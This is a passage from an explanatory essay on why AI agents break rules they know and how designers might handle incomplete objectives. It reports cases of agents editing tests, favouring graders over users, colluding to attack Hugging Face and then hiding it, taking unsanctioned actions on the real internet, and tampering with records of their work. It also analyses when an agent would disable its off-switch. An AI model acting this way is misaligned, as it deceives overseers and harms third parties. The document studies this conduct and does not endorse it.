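The researchers also made the test files read-only, which restored most of the honest performance that agents lost when the tests were hidden. This worked particularly well on Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing tests. But an agent that can't edit the tests complies with the rule without being guided by it, and agents could still cheat by methods that left the files alone.

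Palisade Research's 2025 chess experiments are weaker evidence of knowing disobedience than a breach of a written ban. Palisade asked language models to win against a much stronger chess program, and some reasoning models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the program. Any language model can state the rules of chess, so these models had access to them, and on Suits's account a win by tampering doesn't count. But a model might have taken the request to win as a puzzle about computers rather than a game of chess.

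According to Rogero, the research group Transluce often found that agents in ordinary coding sessions overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

### What training contributes

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If a grader gives full marks to a program that passes its tests by a trick, training makes the agent more likely to use such tricks, even if its instructions forbid them.

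Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether training makes a model favour the grader over the user. They gave versions of o3 different assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grader would reward, then observed what the model did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training went on. By the test for guidance, what the grader would reward guided the model more than what people had asked for.

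In November 2025, Anthropic reported what happens when a model learns to reward hack in the training the company uses for its own products. Rogero describes a drastic increase in other misconduct, including deception, disrupting monitoring systems and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The shortcut still earns a reward, but a model that takes it is now following its instructions and develops less of the other misconduct.

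Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why this works. One plausible explanation resembles *CoinRun*, where the rewards fitted two goals equally well. If the instructions forbid a shortcut but the grader rewards it, the rewards fit both "take this shortcut" and "ignore instructions when that earns reward". Once the instructions permit the shortcut, rewarding it no longer reinforces ignoring instructions. This suggests that stating a rule without enforcing it in training can be worse than having no rule. Suppose the payment company's coding agent had trained on thousands of jobs in which the instructions banned editing tests but the grader gave full marks to agents that edited them. It might have learned to disregard bans in general, including any ban on touching the bank's servers.

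The remedy has limits. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of broad misconduct, so that it appears only in contexts that trigger it. A model that behaves well in a developer's checks may therefore still misbehave in a setting the checks didn't include.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Cheating has become frequent enough to disrupt efforts to measure what models can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR defined cheating as trying to improve the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed.

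The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest estimate is far beyond the range in which the test suite is reliable. METR normally counts cheating as failure. This suits a principal, since a company whose agent faked a repair still needs the repair. But this method may underestimate ability, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and the test doesn't show whether it could.

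### What the Hugging Face agents understood

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

The agents' task was to break into a practice program using one specified weakness. According to METR, the instructions clearly told agents to use only that weakness and said that any other approach would fail. OpenAI also intended the agents to be isolated from one another. But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the specified way, so many agents were accidentally given impossible tasks, like those in *ImpossibleBench*.

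About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they believed it would help the group learn to fool the automated scorer, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began soon joined in. At least one agent described the activity as malicious and stayed out.

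The agents responded to the rule about permitted methods by trying to hide that they had broken it, rather than by complying. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer required. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them, because it didn't check how an agent had reached its answer. But the agents believed that it did, so they spent days looking for ways to make their answers look legitimate. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own work.

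Meanwhile, the agents made rules for one another and often kept them. They developed ways to put an action on hold or veto it, and some waited for permission before changing something another agent was responsible for. One agent reasoned that it could go further because nobody on the message board had issued a hold. So these agents could obey prohibitions, but in this case they looked to their peers for them rather than to OpenAI. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain this, but METR didn't investigate that possibility.

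METR's investigators worry that their picture of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents were running on the same model.

### What the UK's tests authorised

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar incident later that month, though it is less clear what the agents understood. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents had to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. This implies that about 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with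 3% of those with Sol. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

According to OpenAI, the instructions specified which simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had also given the agents internet access to download tools, but nobody had told them what else they were allowed to do with it. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A human tester would probably infer that permission to attack a simulation doesn't extend to strangers' systems, but the agents' instructions didn't state this limit.

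AISI can't yet say when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed everything was part of the test. The evidence so far is mixed. When people publicly challenged one agent's work, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests it expected them to object. But an agent that thought it was playing a role in a simulation might do the same. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going out of scope. That belief can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope when they had what they needed to succeed.

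Later results are mixed on whether newer models respect limits better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, stays within its authorised scope more reliably than Sol. According to OpenAI figures quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test and Astra never did. But on 28 September, AISI announced that in its simulations, Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

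Both results can be correct, because the tests differ. An agent may learn to respect a boundary in situations like those in its training and still cross one elsewhere, just as the *CoinRun* agent found the coin only where it had always been. A lower rate in a developer's tests could also mean that the agent has learned to avoid detection. METR gave this warning in its report on Sol about any later models that visibly misbehaved much less.

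### Whether a model's own account is evidence

Asking an agent afterwards whether it knew it was breaking a rule shows little about what guided it. A model that looks back over a transcript and says "this isn't what the user wanted" is making a new judgement, which a different model could make just as well from the same transcript. The answer shows that the model can recognise the breach when a question draws attention to it, but not that it did so when it acted.

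The objection is sound, but it applies less to the reasoning an agent writes while it works, because that reasoning comes before the act and can influence it. METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that the model was using it. Attacking another company takes a lot of reasoning, so the Hugging Face transcripts are probably informative about what the agents were relying on. But editing a failing test takes very little, so an agent might do it without mentioning the ban.

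Written reasoning can also be a rationalisation. Rogero reports that in Thaman's benchmark, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified an answer that contradicted its task by saying that the software had to remain compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview of Astra that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

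Two kinds of evidence don't depend on what the agent reports about itself. The first is concealment, because an agent that hides an act is behaving as though it expects someone to object. The second is how much the rate of breaches changes under different instructions, which shows how far the instructions guide the agent.

### Three explanations

An agent may break a rule it can state because it forgot the rule during the task. Language models can lose track of instructions in long sessions, which would fit GPT-5 breaking rules much more often on long repair tasks than on short problems. But forgetting can't explain every case. Rogero notes that models sometimes disregard an instruction while referring to it in their reasoning, and the Hugging Face agents discussed the restriction on methods at length.

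Alternatively, the agent may have judged that the rule didn't apply. In one of the *ImpossibleBench* transcripts, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a faulty test and added a comment explaining why the original could not be right. An engineer might do the same and see it as fixing a mistake. If misjudgement is the cause, clearer instructions should help, and they almost eliminated GPT-5's breaches on the short problems. Misjudgement also plausibly explains much of what happened at AISI, where the instructions did not say how agents could use the internet. It is a weaker explanation for METR's 2025 study, in which "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and for the Hugging Face agents, who recognised that the attack was out of scope.

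The third possibility is that training rewarded the agent for ignoring such rules. This is the best explanation of o3's growing tendency to favour the grader over the user. It also fits the Hugging Face incident, though METR did not study how the behaviour in that incident arose. Rogero points out that OpenAI's agents had been exploiting an internal system for over two months while their training continued, and argues that this reinforced the habit of ignoring rules.

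Reward in training can also cause the other two failures. If an agent earns full reward whenever it overlooks a ban or finds an excuse for breaking it, training will strengthen both habits. The agent can then sincerely misjudge a rule, as far as its written reasoning shows, because training rewarded it for misjudging rules. So evidence that an agent misread a rule doesn't show that its training was sound.

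The payment company might learn why its coding agent edits tests by varying the job. It could repeat the ban on editing tests just before the agent first changes the code, which should help if the agent had lost track of the ban. It could add that the ban covers faulty tests too, which should help if the agent had misjudged the rule. It could also give the agent a way to report that it can't finish, which should help if the agent saw no permitted way to end the job. If the agent still edits the tests, the cause probably lies in its training, and the company would do better to make the test files read-only than to keep rewording the ban.

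## How an agent can act on an objective it knows to be incomplete

The coding agent that deleted the old records treated its instruction as a complete statement of what the company wanted. It could instead have treated the instruction as evidence of what the company wanted. The engineer wrote it with certain situations in mind, so it is a better guide to her wishes in those situations than in others. An agent that reasons this way can recognise when its instruction is a poor guide, and then ask, choose a cautious route or stop. Other methods work without this reasoning, by limiting how far the agent may go in pursuing its score.

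### A designer who forgot about lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. In use, the robot also meets lava. The reward function has no penalty for this, so a robot that takes it literally drives into the lava.

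*Inverse reward design* means working backwards from the reward function Alice wrote to the one she would have wanted. The robot does this in four steps:

1. It starts from the environment for which Alice wrote her function, which had grass and dirt but no lava.
2. It works out how a robot that followed her function would behave there.
3. It considers many candidates for the true reward function. A candidate becomes more probable if this behaviour scores well on it, compared with what Alice could have achieved by writing something else.
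4. It plans its route using a sample of the probable candidates instead of a single one.

The third step assumes that Alice is good at her job but not perfect. If *t* is her true reward function and *w* the one she writes, then

*P*(*w* given *t*) ∝ exp(β*V*)

Here *V* is the value, according to *t*, of the behaviour that *w* produces in the original environment, and β is how competent the robot assumes Alice is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each candidate.

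In a world without lava, a candidate objective that heavily penalises lava ranks every route the same way as one that ignores lava. Alice's function is equally good evidence for both, so the robot learns a good deal about grass but stays as uncertain about lava as before.

Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route through the lava takes 4 steps, the detour takes 8, and the robot loses 1 point per step. The robot thinks that entering lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so the direct route has an expected value of −4 and the detour −8. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore drives through the lava, just as the literal robot did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make their robot judge each route by the worst candidate reward in its sample. The direct route is then worth −14, and the robot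 takes the detour.

In simulated grid worlds where 5% of the terrain was lava, the method steered robots away from lava even when they had only raw sensor readings and no separate signal for lava. It did worse when a classifier sorted squares into grass, dirt or target and Alice's rewards depended on those labels, because the robot's candidate reward functions were weighted sums of the sensor readings and it was harder to find one that matched behaviour based on the labels. In another version, lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on the other. The robot went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

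The same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions. The designer can also provide more evidence by writing a separate reward function for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) takes this approach and treats all the functions as observations of what she wants.

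The robot doesn't need to know that lava is bad, but it needs a lot of other knowledge. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes the robot knows which function the designer chose, which alternatives she could have chosen and what behaviour each would produce. The robot must also be able to tell lava from grass, and at least one of its candidate objectives must be close to the true one. Similarly, the coding agent needs to know what kind of job the engineer had in mind when she wrote "make the tests pass". If she was thinking of an ordinary bug in new code, her instruction is no evidence that she would give up old records for a clean test run.

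### An agent whose goal is what the human wants

Inverse reward design learns from one kind of evidence, a written reward function. *Assistance games* generalise the idea. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the standard version, in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows, and the robot has to learn it.

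The agent's goal is "what the human wants". Mara, who set out to pursue whatever goal the golfers had, also knew her goal only by a description, and it didn't help her. The agent in an assistance game is better placed because it has a range of beliefs about what the human might want and a model of how the human's words and actions depend on what the human wants. It also has a reason to find out more, since it can't do well by the human's standard without knowing something about it.

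### What it is worth to let a human decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when an agent would let a human switch it off. The agent is considering one action. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action to the human and waiting while she decides whether to allow it or switch the agent off.

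Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +40 to the human with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4:

| Choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | +40 | 0 | 24 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability *e* | 40(1 − *e*) | −60*e* | 24(1 − 2*e*) |

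A human who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. If she errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 19.2. If her error rate *e* is 0.5, her decisions are no better than chance, and deferring is worth nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the agent's best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The agent defers because the human's choice depends on what she wants and so carries information about it, not because of a special rule about obeying people. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never be better than the agent's best alternative.

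People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the paper models this too. The probability that the human allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β now measures how erratic she is. With β = 20, she allows the good action about 88% of the time and the bad one about 5%, and deferring is worth about 20. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this particular assumption about human error, but the robot still chooses according to its own beliefs.

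The agent must represent that the action might be bad and how the human's decision would depend on whether it is, but it needn't represent whether the action is good.

### How the reason to defer can disappear

The calculation uses the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. If the payoffs stay the same but the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 39 and deferring to a perfect human is worth 39.6. The agent then expects to do better by bypassing the human if it thinks she errs more than about 1.5% of the time, and an agent that is completely certain defers only to a human who never errs.

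This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But if the 99% is a mistake and the true probability is still 60%, an agent that acts at once gives up the 19.2 that even a human who errs one time in ten would have provided.

A wrong prior can produce this kind of confidence. Suppose the coding agent considers only two possible objectives, that the company wants the tests to pass quickly or that it wants them to pass with tidy code. Each answer from the engineer makes one of these more probable. After enough answers, the agent is nearly certain of one and no longer has a reason to defer, even though both are wrong because they leave out the old records.

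An agent can go wrong by either underrating or overrating the human's judgement. If the engineer errs 5% of the time but the agent models her choices as coin tosses, it calculates no gain from asking and loses an option worth 21.6. An example of overrating comes from the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* by Anca Dragan, who worked on both inverse reward design and the off-switch game. She imagines a user asking a model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees only a reservation and approves. An agent that treats this approval as an informed judgement learns that hacking is acceptable.

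The agent may also be able to learn from other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the human's decision being the only source of information. Suppose that by disabling the switch and reading the company's files, the agent could judge the action correctly 95% of the time. Disabling the switch would then be worth 21.6, compared with 19.2 for relying on a human who errs one time in ten, so the agent would prefer to disable it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) raises a different objection to an earlier formulation of the game, in which the robot never learns the human's preferences.

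One reply to these objections is that designers should make the agent's uncertainty accurate, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the value of their game peaked when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty to encourage deference reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

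Dragan replies that agents should keep a distribution over possible reward functions, whereas current training on human feedback settles on a single estimate. A distribution would guard against mistaking coincidences for preferences, as when a model concludes that people want emojis everywhere because they liked a few. She concedes that it would not correct for systematic bias in the feedback.

A defender could also say, correctly within the model, that an agent that has learned enough *should* overrule a fallible human because this serves her better. But people want an off switch mainly for when the agent is confident and wrong, and then the agent's own calculation favors acting without waiting for the human. The argument therefore most reliably protects principals whose agents are already about as uncertain as they should be.

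The model also assumes that the agent is trying to satisfy the human's preferences. Dragan says that ten years ago she worried that a robot told to clean a room would not know to spare a house of cards. She now thinks a language model would know, but she worries that training doesn't make it pursue what it knows people want, and nobody has a reliable way to extract that knowledge. Asking the language model directly isn't enough yet, because she has seen its answers flip when the question is reworded.

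### When the human knows less than the agent

A perfectly rational human can still be the wrong one to decide if she hasn't seen what the agent has seen. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an agent has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the agent knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

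| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff of this policy is 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, the agent therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though it and the human want exactly the same thing and the human makes no mistakes.

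If the agent could tell the human which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. Partial measures are less predictable, since giving the human more information, giving the agent less, or letting them exchange a few limited messages can each make the agent defer *less*.

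This is a reason for the coding agent to do more than ask "May I run this script?" If it also says that the script deletes every record in the old format, the engineer can make a good decision.

### Deciding when to ask

In these games, asking has no downside. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the original off-switch game depend on this assumption. If questions take up the human's time, an agent should ask only when the answer might change what it does and the improvement would outweigh the interruption.

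A simpler rule is to ask whenever uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model score each request from 0 (exactly one correct solution) to 1 (critical details are missing). The model must ask if the score reaches a set threshold. Such thresholds ignore the stakes. Suppose the coding agent has no idea whether the company prefers tabs or spaces, and is 95% sure that the old records are worthless. It is much more uncertain about the formatting, but only the question about the records could prevent a disaster. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) instead recommends asking the question that most reduces uncertainty relevant to the decision. It adds that handing over control is most useful before the agent commits to a course of action. An agent that waits may learn more about whether it needs help, but it may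 also take an irreversible step in the meantime.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, based on assistance games, for language models to decide when to ask the user a question. The model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to some possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after each answer. It asks a question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the effort of reading and answering it.

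In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method also beat an agent that always asked, by about six points. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, only this method asked for less clarification overall when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models asked very little, and higher reasoning effort generally led them to ask even less. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that these models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers without considering whether to ask.

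The users were language models too, so the results don't show how the method would work with people. The method also looks only one step ahead. Relying on corrections makes sense when the agent has given a wrong answer, but not when it has done something that can't be undone, such as erasing the only copy of a customer's records.

The agent must still represent the possibility that matters. If none of its hypotheses includes the old records, none of its simulated answers will either, and it will calculate that asking about them has no value. Its uncertainty must also predict its mistakes well enough to show when it should ask. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models received instructions to place a piece they could confuse with another. Their measured uncertainty was related to their mistakes, but too weakly to reliably determine when to ask a question.

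### Leaving everything else as it was

An agent that can't learn what its objective omits might avoid changing the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse an agent that holds constant every attribute missing from its proxy while it improves the ones included. If the proxy assigns the included attributes the same value as the principal does when everything else is fixed, then every gain in the proxy score is an equal gain in true utility.

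In the ranking service example from earlier, the restricted agent starts from (3, 3, 3, 3) and raises ad revenue and engagement until the budget runs out. It stops at (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3), with a utility of 18.8, compared with 14.1 for the unrestricted agent. The restriction's drawback appears when the agent starts from (1, 1, 7, 7). Diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units of budget, so the restricted agent can do nothing and utility stays at 16.

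Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the restriction works much better if the designers keep revising the proxy. In each revision, the designers include the attribute that currently adds the most utility per unit of budget and the one that adds the least, and the agent trades these against each other. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the agent could first trade well-being for revenue to reach (5, 1, 7, 5), with a utility of 18, and then trade diversity for engagement to reach (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. The designers need to know the complete list of attributes to do this, although the agent's proxy never includes more than two at a time.

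The agent still has to recognise the unmentioned attributes to hold them constant. If nobody can list them, designers can instead use an *impact penalty*, which lowers the agent's score for changing the world, whichever attributes it changes. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed penalising large differences between the probable states of the world and those that would have been probable if the agent had never existed. Other researchers have tried to learn from demonstrations which changes to penalise.

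It is hard to measure impact in a way that matches what people care about. Deleting the old records changes fewer lines of code than repairing the date handling, but far more stored data. The penalty also cannot simply count every effect, because the company wants a large one. A repaired payment service changes thousands of bank balances by processing charges that would have failed without the agent. A heavy penalty could discourage the repair, while a light one might not stop the agent from deleting the records. Someone has to supply part of the knowledge that the instruction left out in order to set the penalty well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves expect impact minimisation to remain hard to implement robustly.

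### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed *quantilizers* in 2015. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer reduces this danger by limiting how selective the agent can be in choosing its actions.

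The agent starts from a *base distribution*, a set of ordinary ways to do the job, each with a probability. For the coding agent, these could be the ways human engineers make such repairs. The agent ranks them by proxy score, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its base probability. With *q* = 0.001, it chooses from the top thousandth.

Every option that it keeps becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every option below the cut-off becomes impossible. (An option on the boundary falls in between.) No option's probability can therefore rise by more than a factor of 1/*q*, which gives a limit on any kind of harm:

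*expected cost* ≤ (1/*q*) × *base cost*

Suppose engineers destroy valuable records in one job out of a million, and each such disaster has a cost of 1. With *q* = 0.001, the quantilizer destroys them in at most one job out of a thousand. It reaches this limit only if all the disastrous options are in the top thousandth. A maximiser would destroy the records every time if that gave the highest score. The limit applies to every cost that can't be negative, including those nobody has thought of, so the agent needn't represent the missing part of its objective.

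The agent still needs a representation of ordinary behaviour that is safe enough to start from. A limit of one disaster per thousand jobs is high for a company that runs ten thousand, since it allows up to ten disasters. If *q* is one in a million, the limit rises to one disaster per job and guarantees nothing. The agent must also select among whole plans rather than one step at a time. If it quantilizes each of ten successive steps with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution.

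This protection lowers the agent's score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that quantilize because some of the rewards they observe are false. It estimates that in one example, an agent would probably give up about 20% of its observed reward to choose at random from a large range of winning strategies. Cross and colleagues take their results on small errors in an agent's values as a reason to favour designs like this over training alone.

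For language models, the closest tests use *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. No response becomes more than *n* times as likely as it was for the original model, so best-of-1,000 has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), average true reward eventually fell as *n* grew, and stopping at the right *n* avoided the loss. The researchers could see where true reward peaked because the language-model experiments used a second reward model to stand in for it, but a company that could measure its true objective this way would have little need for the proxy.

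*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n but lowers the scores of responses that are unlike the model's usual ones, because a reward model may be accurate only on typical responses. Like the lava-avoiding robot's pessimism, this method depends on unfamiliar responses being the dangerous ones. Neither experiment trained a quantilizer, and a contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls how to train one an open problem.

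Even a perfect quantilizer would inherit the mistakes in its base distribution. Most human engineers would send trial charges to the bank's misleadingly named live server, so an agent that picks from the best of what engineers do would very likely send them too.

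## Whether a rulebook can supply the missing access

If a colleague had written in a guidelines file that the bank's misleadingly named server was live, the agent might not have sent trial charges to it. Rulebooks are good at supplying private facts like this, and they can also state limits that people usually leave unsaid.

But a written rule changes what an agent does only if several steps succeed. Someone has to write the rule, and it has to reach the agent through training, the prompt or a file the agent opens. The agent then has to notice that the rule applies, work out what it requires in that case and give it enough weight against the goal. Suppose the payment company, having lost its old records once, adds "Never delete customer records" to its guidelines. This rule can fail at any of these steps.

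### Detailed rules and stated purposes

Companies that develop language models also write rulebooks, which apply wherever people use the model. OpenAI calls its rulebook the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that every policy in the document, and every instruction from a developer or user, has a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. A few hard rules hold whatever anyone asks, such as the rule against helping a user build a bomb. Most other policies are defaults that people can change. A user who asks for a comic "roast" should generally get one, because the request outranks the default against abuse. The document also contains short examples of good and bad answers. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical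 justification.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, but in it Anthropic mostly explains what it wants and why, and asks the model to use judgement. One of its reasons is how training generalises. Suppose developers train a model to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person. Anthropic worries that the model would learn the much broader lesson of putting covering itself ahead of the needs of the person it is talking to.

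OpenAI gives several reasons for writing detailed rules. Public rules let people tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or what OpenAI intended. A model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows a user's full situation, so a specific rule can compensate for facts the model lacks. Finally, OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model could not work out the right behaviour from an instruction such as "be helpful and safe", because people disagree about which trade-offs are right and intelligence doesn't settle the disagreement. This last argument shows that someone has to choose between values, but not that the choice must take the form of detailed rules. A ranked list of purposes is also a choice, though it is harder to check.

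OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm reduction, honesty, human agency and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI treats faithfulness as the basis of the other four and does not equate it with literal obedience. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference for predictable hours that they mentioned earlier, if it shows the assumption and lets them correct it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* says the change echoes Anthropic's approach. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the contrast between the two companies' approaches has, if anything, widened, because the Model Spec still consists of principles for action while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character.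 The revision also cut back OpenAI's advice to "love humanity" and "be curious".

### Rules that conflict with one another

A longer rulebook covers more cases, but its rules are also more likely to conflict. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, note that this was a well-known problem with early expert systems, programs that reasoned from large sets of hand-written rules. A small change to one rule could force revisions to many others. They propose having a language model turn goals into logical rules and an automatic checker reject any that contradict the existing ones. Such a checker could confirm that the ban on deleting records is consistent with the company's other rules, but not that the ban captures what the company wants.

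Developers write their model specifications in prose, which is harder to check for contradictions. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues looked for problems in these specifications by observing how models behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two legitimate values, and sent them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In over 70,000 cases, the models differed significantly in which values they favoured. Since the companies have different rulebooks, they also compared OpenAI's models with OpenAI's Model Spec. Where models disagreed strongly, all the OpenAI models broke the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere.

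Some of these cases revealed contradictions. For instance, under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also withhold dangerous help. When a request could be either innocent or harmful, a model may be unable to do both. Other passages were ambiguous, and the language models that judged the answers often disagreed about whether an answer complied. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the results don't show how often rules conflict in ordinary use. Models may also disagree because of their training rather than a flaw in the text.

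Examples of difficult cases can resolve some of these ambiguities. thezvi complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers. In one, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation shows that the user has a severe peanut allergy. The model should mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. But pad thai normally comes with peanuts, so it is a strange choice for a lesson in handling context. An example in which someone deletes every old record would also have an obvious answer, so the payment company would learn little from it about how its agent reads the rule. An example about duplicate records would be more useful.

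### Getting the rule to the agent

The payment company can put its rule in the agent's prompt or in a file. A developer can also train a model to follow rules that aren't in its prompt or files. If the training only rewards good answers, the model has to infer the rules from examples and may infer the wrong ones, as the *CoinRun* agent did.

*Deliberative alignment* is a method for teaching a model the text of the rules as well. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2024. It has four steps:

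1. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, and reasons about the policy before it answers.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the reasoning and answers, and the researchers keep the best ones.
3. The researchers remove the policy from the requests and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it unaided.
4. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a judge with access to the policy rewards answers that comply.

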